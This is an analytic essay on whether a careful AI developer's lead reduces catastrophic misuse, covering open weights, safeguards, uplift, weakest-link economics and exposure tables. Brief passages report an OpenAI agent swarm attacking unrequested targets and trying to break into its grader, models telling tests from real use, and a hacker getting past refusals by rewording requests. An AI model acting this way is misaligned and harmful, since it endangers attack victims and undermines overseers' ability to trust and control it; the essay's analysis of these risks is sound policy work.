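# Whether the Identity of the Leading AI Developer Changes the Risk of Catastrophic Misuse

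## What is being asked: leads, careful developers and catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The usual examples are an engineered disease, a cyberattack on essential services and an attack on the financial system. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the models that could help with such an attack. They differ in how they test their models, whom they allow to use them and whether they publish them for anyone to download. People who work on the problem disagree about how much it matters which of these companies is ahead.

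Most AI executives, when asked in private what they fear most, name a pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop, according to the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*. The column also cites a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which asked 272 researchers to judge 24 risks from AI. Assuming that efforts to reduce the risk continue, the researchers estimated a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Such an event has no precedent, so the estimate is better evidence that specialists take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

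### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is one of two ways AI might cause harm on this scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally, and loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In misuse, a person intends the harm and the model does what that person wants, whereas in loss of control the AI acts against its developers' wishes.

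An incident from the summer of 2026 was a loss of control rather than misuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) recounts that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A criminal gang might seek the same result with the same techniques, but that would be misuse, and different precautions would apply.

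*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes misuse of a model from loss of control over it. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A model can pose one danger without the other. No outsider can misuse a model that a company keeps entirely to itself, but that model might still escape control inside the company. A perfectly obedient model would be very useful to an attacker. A developer's record on one danger is therefore weak evidence about the other.

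Misuse and loss of control can overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control is desirable. This misuse might then lead to loss of control.

### Frontiers, thresholds and uplift

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. A lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it. For the developer that is behind, the same interval is called a lag. Leads are measured in months and apply to particular abilities, so a company can be ahead in writing software but behind in biology.

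The effect of a lead on misuse depends partly on how the followers release their models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their main models on their own computers and sell access. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) defines open weights as trained weights "released for anyone to download and run", and uses "open source" for models whose training data and code are published as well. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer cannot recall open weights, and that users can more easily remove the safeguards and can run the model where nobody monitors it. They also note large benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources.

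Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping attackers. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and vetting users. None is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so if a request gets past one, the next may stop it.

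Some harmful answers matter more than others, since much dangerous information is already in libraries and on the internet. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more likely an attacker is to succeed with AI than with the other tools available. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of building a weapon with textbooks and search engines, and a 3% chance with a certain model. The uplift is two percentage points. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a second one adds almost no danger, because the group could get the same help anyway. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk. The same model can therefore be dangerous to release in January but nearly harmless to release in December, if an equally capable one has become freely available in between.

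The dangerous threshold is the capability level at which a model gives an attacker substantial help toward catastrophic harm. It may differ between biology, software and finance, and developers find it hard to tell when a model has crossed it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

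Suppose a careful developer crosses the threshold in January and a second developer publishes open weights of equal ability in July. For six months, an attacker has to get past the careful developer's safeguards, steal its model, or work without a model that capable. From July, the attacker can avoid those safeguards by downloading the second model.

### Three routes to misuse

The most direct way to get access to a dangerous model is to become a customer of the leading developer. The leader's identity matters most clearly here, because the leader chooses the filters, decides whom to serve and can close an account when it sees someone preparing an attack. If a careful company replaced a careless one in the lead, misuse by this route would immediately become harder.

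An attacker can instead use a follower's model or a copy of the leader's. A follower writes its own safeguards, and nobody can enforce them if it publishes the model's weights. Someone can copy the leader's model by stealing its weights, or copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A stolen model is as free of supervision as a downloaded one. The leader can protect its weights, watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, and hold back a model that others would copy. These measures mainly affect when attackers gain a capability, and the follower or thief determines what they can do with it afterwards.

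The third possibility is that the attacker is the leader itself, a faction within it, or the government that has power over it. Safeguards against customers are of little use in this case, because whoever administers them can switch them off. Amodei has this possibility partly in mind when he writes in his November essay that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, though the worry could extend to other states too. The leader's identity matters a great deal here, but the relevant qualities are legal limits, internal checks and restraint in the use of power. A company may filter its customers' requests very well without having any of these.

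A long lead has opposite effects on these routes. It delays the spread of dangerous capabilities to users of less guarded models, but during that time one company or state has a capability that nobody else can match.

### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead among models that the public can use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's model of that name first of 74, with 65 points. Among the three companies' best models, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, with 60 points. The order is recent. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI, 58 to 57, with Google's best model at 50.

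Which developer leads also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, but judges it poor at software engineering. Those fields include cybersecurity and biology, whereas none of the nine tests behind the Artificial Analysis score is devoted to cyberattacks or biological weapons. An overall ranking is only a rough guide to which company's model would help an attacker most.

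The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cyber skills alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months.

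All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Companies usually keep such information to themselves. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He said that the decision "took some consideration" because it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. Anthropic's chief scientist responded with Anthropic's own curve. Even these figures are weak evidence of who is ahead because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science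 problems.

How developers rank on their unreleased models matters more for some routes to misuse than for others. Customers can misuse only what a company sells, so for that route the relevant leader is the developer with the strongest public model. A thief, an insider or a government could go after the strongest model a developer has, released or not, and outsiders may not know which developer leads on that measure.

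### What makes a developer careful

A developer is careful about misuse if it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, safeguards or withholds the models that have them, and protects its weights from theft. Outsiders can see whether a company published test results before or after a release, whether independent testers could get past the safeguards, and whether a bad result ever led the company to delay or restrict a product. Protection against theft is harder for them to judge, because describing the defences in full would help thieves.

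Written policies are the easiest evidence of a developer's care to find, but also the weakest. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but most such measures remained voluntary. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could test diligently and still miss a dangerous ability.

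Amodei proposes a stronger check in his September essay. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals.

Which developers count as careful remains in dispute, partly because the companies that claim the label have a stake in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. He also observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection means that any developer's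 account of its own caution needs outside confirmation, whether the developer is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot or another company. It does not show that Anthropic's safeguards are poor.

People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Someone who thinks wide access to AI protects the public may regard a company that publishes its model weights as the responsible one, while someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may count every attempt to advance the frontier against a company, however good its filters. A company can also do well on one item and badly on another, or change its conduct from one year to the next, so "careful" is safest as a description of particular practices at a particular time.

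### Four answers

Those who want a careful developer in the lead argue that it can keep the most dangerous models from attackers, let defenders use them first, and draw rivals into matching its practices, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. Their most direct opponents reply that attackers will go to the least careful developer able to build a dangerous model, so the leader's caution can at most delay misuse. Others think the main danger is the competition itself, because every company that tries to win or keep the lead brings dangerous capabilities closer and has reason to skimp on safety work. A further group would rely on laws, outside inspection and a spread of power that can restrain whoever is in front, rather than on any single leader.

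These answers overlap more than their advocates sometimes admit. Amodei rejects the idea that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says a company can set an example without being first. He thinks the example works better when the company is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

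## The case for a careful developer in the lead

Amodei is willing to speed up the field by being ahead because he thinks the danger from AI can be changed. In his November essay, he argues that the chance of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. On his view, a careful company can make its own models safer and influence everyone else's. Anthropic's founders expected it to publish safety techniques that rivals could adopt, attract talented people who wanted to work somewhere responsible, and tell the public enough about the risks to improve oversight. By Amodei's standard, Anthropic succeeds if the world faces less risk from AI than it would have without the company.

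His theory covers AI risk in general, but a careful company's lead could reduce misuse in particular in four ways.

### Withholding dangerous models

A careful developer in the lead can keep a dangerous model to itself, or sell it only with safeguards, until a rival catches up. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) promises more broadly that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling means training with more computing power, so OpenAI would hold back models it had not yet built as well as finished ones.

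A developer can withhold a dangerous model only if it recognizes the danger, and Anthropic's experience assessing the risk of biological weapons shows how hard that is. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes the problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026). In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A careful developer may choose to act despite this uncertainty, but it will struggle to persuade others to do the same.

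Withholding also fails if someone steals the model. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would reach capabilities that seemed, under the old policy, to call for protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. A leading developer might therefore keep a model from criminals and still lose it to a determined government. Karnofsky worries less about terrorists acting alone. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that anyone with the resources to steal a model, retrain it and run it probably had an easier way to build a weapon.

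### Equipping defenders first

A leader can also let defenders use a model before attackers have anything like it. The people who protect banks, hospitals and power grids could then look for weaknesses and repair them. Pachocki calls the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. He expects that defenders will later need AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection. He adds that this should not become an excuse for recklessness.

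Karnofsky argues that if the more careful companies have the best models and the most customers, people who want to preserve the rule of law will be using most of the world's AI. He expects the side with more resources to win, as the police generally do against criminals, even though criminals ignore rules that the police must follow. The comparison is less reassuring for catastrophic misuse, because a city can live with some burglaries, but one successful release of an engineered disease could kill millions. Karnofsky himself says that biological weapons may favor attackers more than any other threat.

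A lead therefore helps defenders only if they get access early, can fix weaknesses quickly, and build protections that still work once attackers have the same model.

### Spending the lead on safety

A company that is three months ahead can spend two months testing a model and still release it first, but a company that is two weeks ahead would lose its lead by running the same tests. Wiblin and Karnofsky call the burden of such work the "safety tax". Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic can bear it because many of its best employees joined specifically to do safety work. Their talent gives the company some slack, and using it for safety helps to keep them.

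Karnofsky also thinks the tax can be reduced. Solar power needed years of subsidized research before it could compete with coal, and he hopes some safeguards will follow the same path. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Anthropic had to work hard to make them function, and harder to make them cheap. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the work this required across many departments. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that customers use, and other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide on exemptions, and make sure partner companies selling the models ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to trick without a written policy requiring it, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the attention it took.

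A company under pressure may use its lead only to stay ahead. When Wiblin suggested that competition might eventually force Anthropic to put everything into keeping up, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility".

Amodei's proposals suggest that one company's lead may be too short for the safety work needed. In September, he wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He is writing mainly about keeping control of AI, but safeguards against misuse also take time to build. No developer is known to be a year ahead of its closest rivals. Amodei wants to gain the time by having the leading companies slow down together, with government support, rather than by using Anthropic's lead. That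 way, none of them would lose its commercial position by being careful.

### Changing rivals and laws

Amodei's main example of a race to the top comes from hiring. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. Once a few have, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has sometimes seen customers and journalists have a similar effect.

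Karnofsky puts more weight on making safety measures easy enough for other companies to copy. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he used to run, paid for campaigns that asked grocers and fast-food chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Many companies agreed quickly because the change cost them little and refusing brought bad publicity. He thinks AI companies could adopt a long list of precautions for the same reasons. A company with popular models can also publish what it learns about how people use and misuse them, which informs governments and the public even if no rival does the same.

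A leader can also influence laws. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. This doesn't establish how much Anthropic's example influenced the other companies or whether they became safer.

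In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed going further than the transparency laws that Anthropic had backed. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and governments could block unsafe models. As evidence that the danger had arrived, Amodei cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in his view proved that frontier models could help disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. The leading developer can give lawmakers this kind of evidence before anyone else can.

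All of this depends on rivals caring what recruits, customers or lawmakers think. Wiblin doubted that they all do, citing Elon Musk's AI company xAI, whose model Grok began calling itself Hitler after an update. The press covered the episode widely, but xAI kept hiring. Karnofsky replied that even xAI had a written safety policy and took some precautions. He expected some companies to stay behind the others on safety, but thought the world could still be much safer than if nobody had tried.

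Influence also requires less of a lead than the other benefits do, since a company can set an example without being first. A company has to develop a capability before its rivals to withhold it from the world or give it to defenders early. Much of what Amodei and Karnofsky say therefore supports having a careful company near the front, but not necessarily in the lead.

### Would someone worse take its place?

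The case for all these benefits depends on the belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful people build it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". Anthropic's reasoning is that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

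Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of this belief. He told 80,000 Hours that too many AI developers do not want to slow down at all, so he thinks it is badly mistaken to see AI development, as many people do, as a trap in which every company would like to slow down but dares not do so alone. Some developers do not believe in the dangers, and others may accept them for a chance at enormous success. He thinks these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire people who want to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he would expect only a slight slowdown. He would welcome that slowdown in itself but thinks the world would be worse off overall.

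Suppose, for illustration, that without a certain careful company, a careless one would cross the dangerous threshold in January 2029. With the careful company in the race, it crosses in January 2028, and the extra competition leads the careless one to cross in July 2028. Defenders gain six months with a model that attackers lack, but the world loses the following six months, when attackers would otherwise have had no such model. The careful company has helped if the first six months are worth more than the second. If Karnofsky is right that leaving the race would slow the field only slightly, the second period is short.

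Wiblin objected that around 2019 to 2021, when only a few companies were working on advanced AI, their leaders were all fairly worried about it, so restraint by one might have encouraged restraint by the others. He added that some leaders might privately be more worried than they admit. Karnofsky partly accepted the first point, but doubted that restraint would have caused a long delay or that anyone would have used the delay well. He said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone secretly wanted to slow down, but it would surprise him to learn this of Musk, of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or of AI developers in China.

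Since then, several leading figures have said openly that they want to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. For Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, the situation now looks more like the trap Karnofsky rejected. His argument still has force if other capable developers would carry on regardless. Amodei adds that a halt would leave powerful AI to authoritarian states, a claim more about countries than companies.

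The belief that other developers would continue if it paused has already affected Anthropic's commitments. Many people had read its earlier policy as a promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) released on February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the poorest safeguards would decide how fast AI advanced, and more careful companies would no longer be able to study how to make it safe. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

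Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, writes that the policy was never meant to make responsible companies slow down alone. He allows that a pause by one company could be right if it would alert the rest of the world. GovAI concludes that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to maintain commitments nobody will follow, but that the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

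Neither Karnofsky nor GovAI resolves a tension in this argument. The public has reason to want a careful company in the lead partly because that company would stop when a less careful one would not. But if it may continue whenever a less careful rival is close behind, it will be least free to stop in the conditions that were supposed to make its care valuable.

### Joe Carlsmith's doubts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about the risk that AI will seek power, concluded in November 2025, shortly before he went to work at Anthropic, that the company's effect on the world was probably positive. Companies at the frontier can do some useful things better than others can, such as studying the most advanced models, sharing credible evidence of danger and showing that precautions are practical. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He weighed this against its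 part in intensifying competition and bringing powerful AI closer, and the possibility that it would release something dangerous itself. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

He was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He pointed out that anyone who imagines a world without Anthropic must also imagine what its employees would be doing instead. Some might be improving safety at other companies, in government or at independent organizations. He was also wary of arguments that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would badly hurt the company.

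Carlsmith supported the company but was severely critical of the whole effort to build advanced AI. He put the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future at more than ten percent, and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He believed no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. In his view, the benefits of such AI could not justify building it with current knowledge, and the only serious justification was that someone else would build it anyway. He warned that people can also use this reasoning as an excuse to join in. He favored worldwide limits on development and thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, though he wished he were more confident that it would.

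Carlsmith was mainly concerned with AI escaping human control, so his conclusion does not apply directly to misuse. But his doubts that a company will accept large losses when it matters apply equally to withholding a product that could help build a weapon.

### A claim that any developer can make

OpenAI's founders started from much the same reasoning as Anthropic's. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, someone other than Google should do it first. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the new organization released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. Pachocki says OpenAI decided around 2017 to seek far more computing power for a similar reason, believing this was the only way to stay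 at the frontier and influence the effects of AI.

The founders soon had the same suspicion of one another. In *OpenAI Email Archives*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create a dictatorship with advanced AI. They then told Musk that it was a bad idea to structure OpenAI so that he could become a dictator, and told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. Musk later founded xAI, and several people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman was worried that August that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI.

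The emails record what rivals feared about Hassabis, not what he thought, and Musk's suspicions of DeepMind do not show that xAI is any safer. But these examples show how easily the argument for a careful leader can create more competitors. Each founder who distrusts the existing developers has a reason to start another company, and each new company gives the others one more rival to stay ahead of. One of these companies may still be right that it is the most careful, but its sincerity is poor evidence of that, because its rivals may be just as sincere.

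People inside the companies disagree about this too. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, posted in support. Coxon was criticizing the race to build AI that improves itself, so his statement does not establish which company has better safeguards against misuse. But it shows that someone who knows a company's safety work well can still reject its claim to be the responsible one.

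Karnofsky suggests deciding whether to trust an AI company by looking at everything it has done rather than any single promise. He would compare it with other companies that are trying to succeed and give more weight to its decisions than to its words. Anyone who cannot do this can decline to trust any of them. Wiblin might prefer that option because he felt that OpenAI had only partly kept its early promises, and he did not want to be fooled again.

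### The money at stake

Anthropic's employees and shareholders gain if people accept that a careful company should lead, which is the kind of interest Karpf pointed to. A reputation for safety also helps a company recruit, as Amodei himself says, so a company can benefit from talking about caution even when it sacrifices little to be cautious.

Karnofsky has more at stake than most because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Wiblin estimated in 2025 that the family's holding was worth tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias completely legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money but did not expect anyone to believe him, and that listeners should judge his arguments with his possible biases in mind. Carlsmith also accepted shares. He acknowledged that they might bias him, said he also valued the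 money for his own security and for what he could give away, and left open whether he would give the shares up later.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that it has supported regulation even when critics accused it of exaggerating the dangers or trying to write rules that favored itself. Such decisions are good evidence if outsiders can check what the company gave up each time and what it would otherwise have done. The most informative cases are those where safety and profit conflicted. Staying at the frontier is seldom one of them, because the strategy that Amodei and Karnofsky recommend for safety also makes their company valuable.

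## The case that the least careful capable developer sets the risk

Even a careful company controls only its own models. An attacker needs just one model that is capable enough and lacks effective safeguards. If three companies' models refuse to explain how to make a virus more contagious, but a fourth company's equally capable model explains it, the three refusals delay the attacker only slightly.

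When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections in case the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, praised these precautions in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) but doubted that they would protect the public for long. He saw no secret technique behind Claude Opus 4, so he expected other developers to match it, and no American law required them to be as careful. OpenAI had previewed o1, then the leading model for step-by-step reasoning, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rough equal that anyone could download. Anthropic tested DeepSeek's model and called it the most concerning model the company had examined, because it had few if any guardrails against questions about biological weapons. The model was not yet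 good enough at biology for this to matter much, and Adler notes that Anthropic had an incentive to criticize a rival.

As the number of capable developers grows, so does the chance that at least one will fail to safeguard its model. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that even if the leader makes its model impossible to misuse, at least one competitor probably won't. Suppose each developer independently has a 95% chance of safeguarding its model properly. The chance that all of them succeed is 86% with three developers and 36% with twenty.

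As costs fall, more developers become capable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that a given capability becomes cheaper to reach as chips and training methods improve. The biggest spender reaches it first, and developers with smaller budgets follow. The same improvements let the biggest spender build something better still, so it can keep its lead indefinitely while older capabilities spread to others. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that cost. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required.

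If this is right, it matters little which of several careful companies leads. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The LessWrong post *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* argued that Anthropic's closest rivals would probably have handled such a model responsibly too. Its author worried more about open models catching up. Anthropic warned in April that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers with no commitment to using them safely. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

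### The lowest part of the dyke

Economists call protection that is only as good as its worst part a weakest-link public good. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with the example of an imaginary circular island called Anarchia, which the blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells. Four people each own a piece of the island and decide how high to build the dyke on their own land. If three build high and one builds low, the whole island floods.

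Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what self-interested people do in this position. Suppose two people share a system. Person i puts in effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The probability that it works, P, depends only on the smaller of the two efforts. Each person chooses the effort that makes this as large as possible:

vᵢ × P(min(x₁, x₂)) − cᵢ × xᵢ

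Each person has a stopping point, beyond which more effort isn't worth the burden even if the other person matches it. Effort above the other person's level is wasted. If one would stop at 8 units of effort and the other at 3, they may settle on any equal level up to 3, but no higher. The person who gains least relative to the burden of the effort therefore sets the limit.

An AI developer may settle for weak safeguards without wishing anyone harm. It pays for the safeguards itself, while most victims of an attack would be people unconnected to it. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may invest too little in preventing harm to others.

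Varian's model also allows for a limited race to the top. When both people choose at once, they may settle on a low level of care because each expects little from the other. When one chooses first and the other sees the choice, they end at the highest level both would accept, which is 3 in the example. A careful leader can therefore raise a follower's care only as far as the follower would willingly go.

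Other kinds of protection depend only on the greatest effort, as when a city has several walls and needs just one of them to hold. Varian calls this the best-shot case. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to AI. It treats basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. It says a technical breakthrough, however, could be a best shot if others can adopt it. Fixing a flaw in a widely used program involves both. Someone has to discover the flaw only once, and a careful leader with the best model is well placed to do it. But each hospital or power company must then install the repair, and an attacker can look for one that hasn't.

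Anarchia also differs from AI development because its four landowners are all there from the start. Until a second developer crosses the dangerous threshold, the first is the only one capable of helping an attacker, so its care determines the risk. How much that period helps depends on how much time defenders need.

### How much exposure a lead removes

Suppose defences against a dangerous capability start working D months after any developer first discovers it, and a careless developer gives attackers free use of the capability as soon as it has it. If the careless developer trails a careful one by five months, attackers have the capability for D − 5 months before the defences work, or zero months if D is less than five. If the careless developer leads, attackers have it for D months before the defences work.

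| Months needed for defences (D) | Exposure if the careless developer leads | Exposure if the careful developer leads by 5 months | Exposure if the careful developer leads by 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | 58 |

The careful developer's lead removes all the exposure if defences take four months, but only a twelfth of it if they take sixty. The last column shows the case where the careful leader's presence helps the follower catch up, perhaps because the follower learns from its published methods, trains on its outputs or spends more to compete. If this cuts the lag to two months, the lead removes only half the exposure when defences take four months and a thirtieth when they take sixty.

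A twelfth of sixty months is five months, which is more than the lead saves when D is four. If every month of exposure carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, cutting sixty months to fifty-five would lower the total chance from about 45.3% to 42.5%. That reduction could be worth a great deal of effort, but the chance of catastrophe would still be above 40% with the careful developer in the lead.

The calculation leaves out several things that would favor the careful leader. It assumes defenders start work at the same time whoever leads, but a careless developer might not test for the capability or tell anyone about it. If defenders took three months to notice, exposure would last D + 3 months. It also treats defenses as useless until they are complete, although repairing the most important systems first would reduce the danger early. And it assumes that the follower arrives on schedule. Interconnects'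 *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* objects that critics wrongly treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed. It adds that earlier alarms about open-weight models, after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and released GPT-4 in 2023, faded. Those models were far weaker than Mythos Preview, so their history is little evidence of what an open model of its ability would do.

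The calculation also favors the careful leader by assuming that nobody can misuse or steal its model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He had little skill, and even edited his own résumé on the server from which he launched the attacks. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with an open-weight model on his own computer, but he didn't need one for these attacks. The break-ins were far from catastrophic, and developers may guard more closely against requests about pathogens, but the least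 careful capable developer is sometimes one with a good reputation.

The danger may also change over a month of exposure, since attackers need time to learn what a new model can do. And as the frontier advances, each new dangerous capability starts another period of exposure, perhaps before defenders have dealt with the previous capability.

### Adaptation buffers

If D is long, shortening it does more good than any plausible lead. Cutting D from sixty months to thirty removes thirty months of exposure, six times as much as a five-month lead. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, urges governments to concentrate on shortening D. She accepts that AI may help terrorists carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions. But she rejects a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep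 dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards.

Toner's reason is that misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. Governments can watch the few companies that can afford to work at the frontier, but a fixed capability soon gets cheap. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive as they became less effective.

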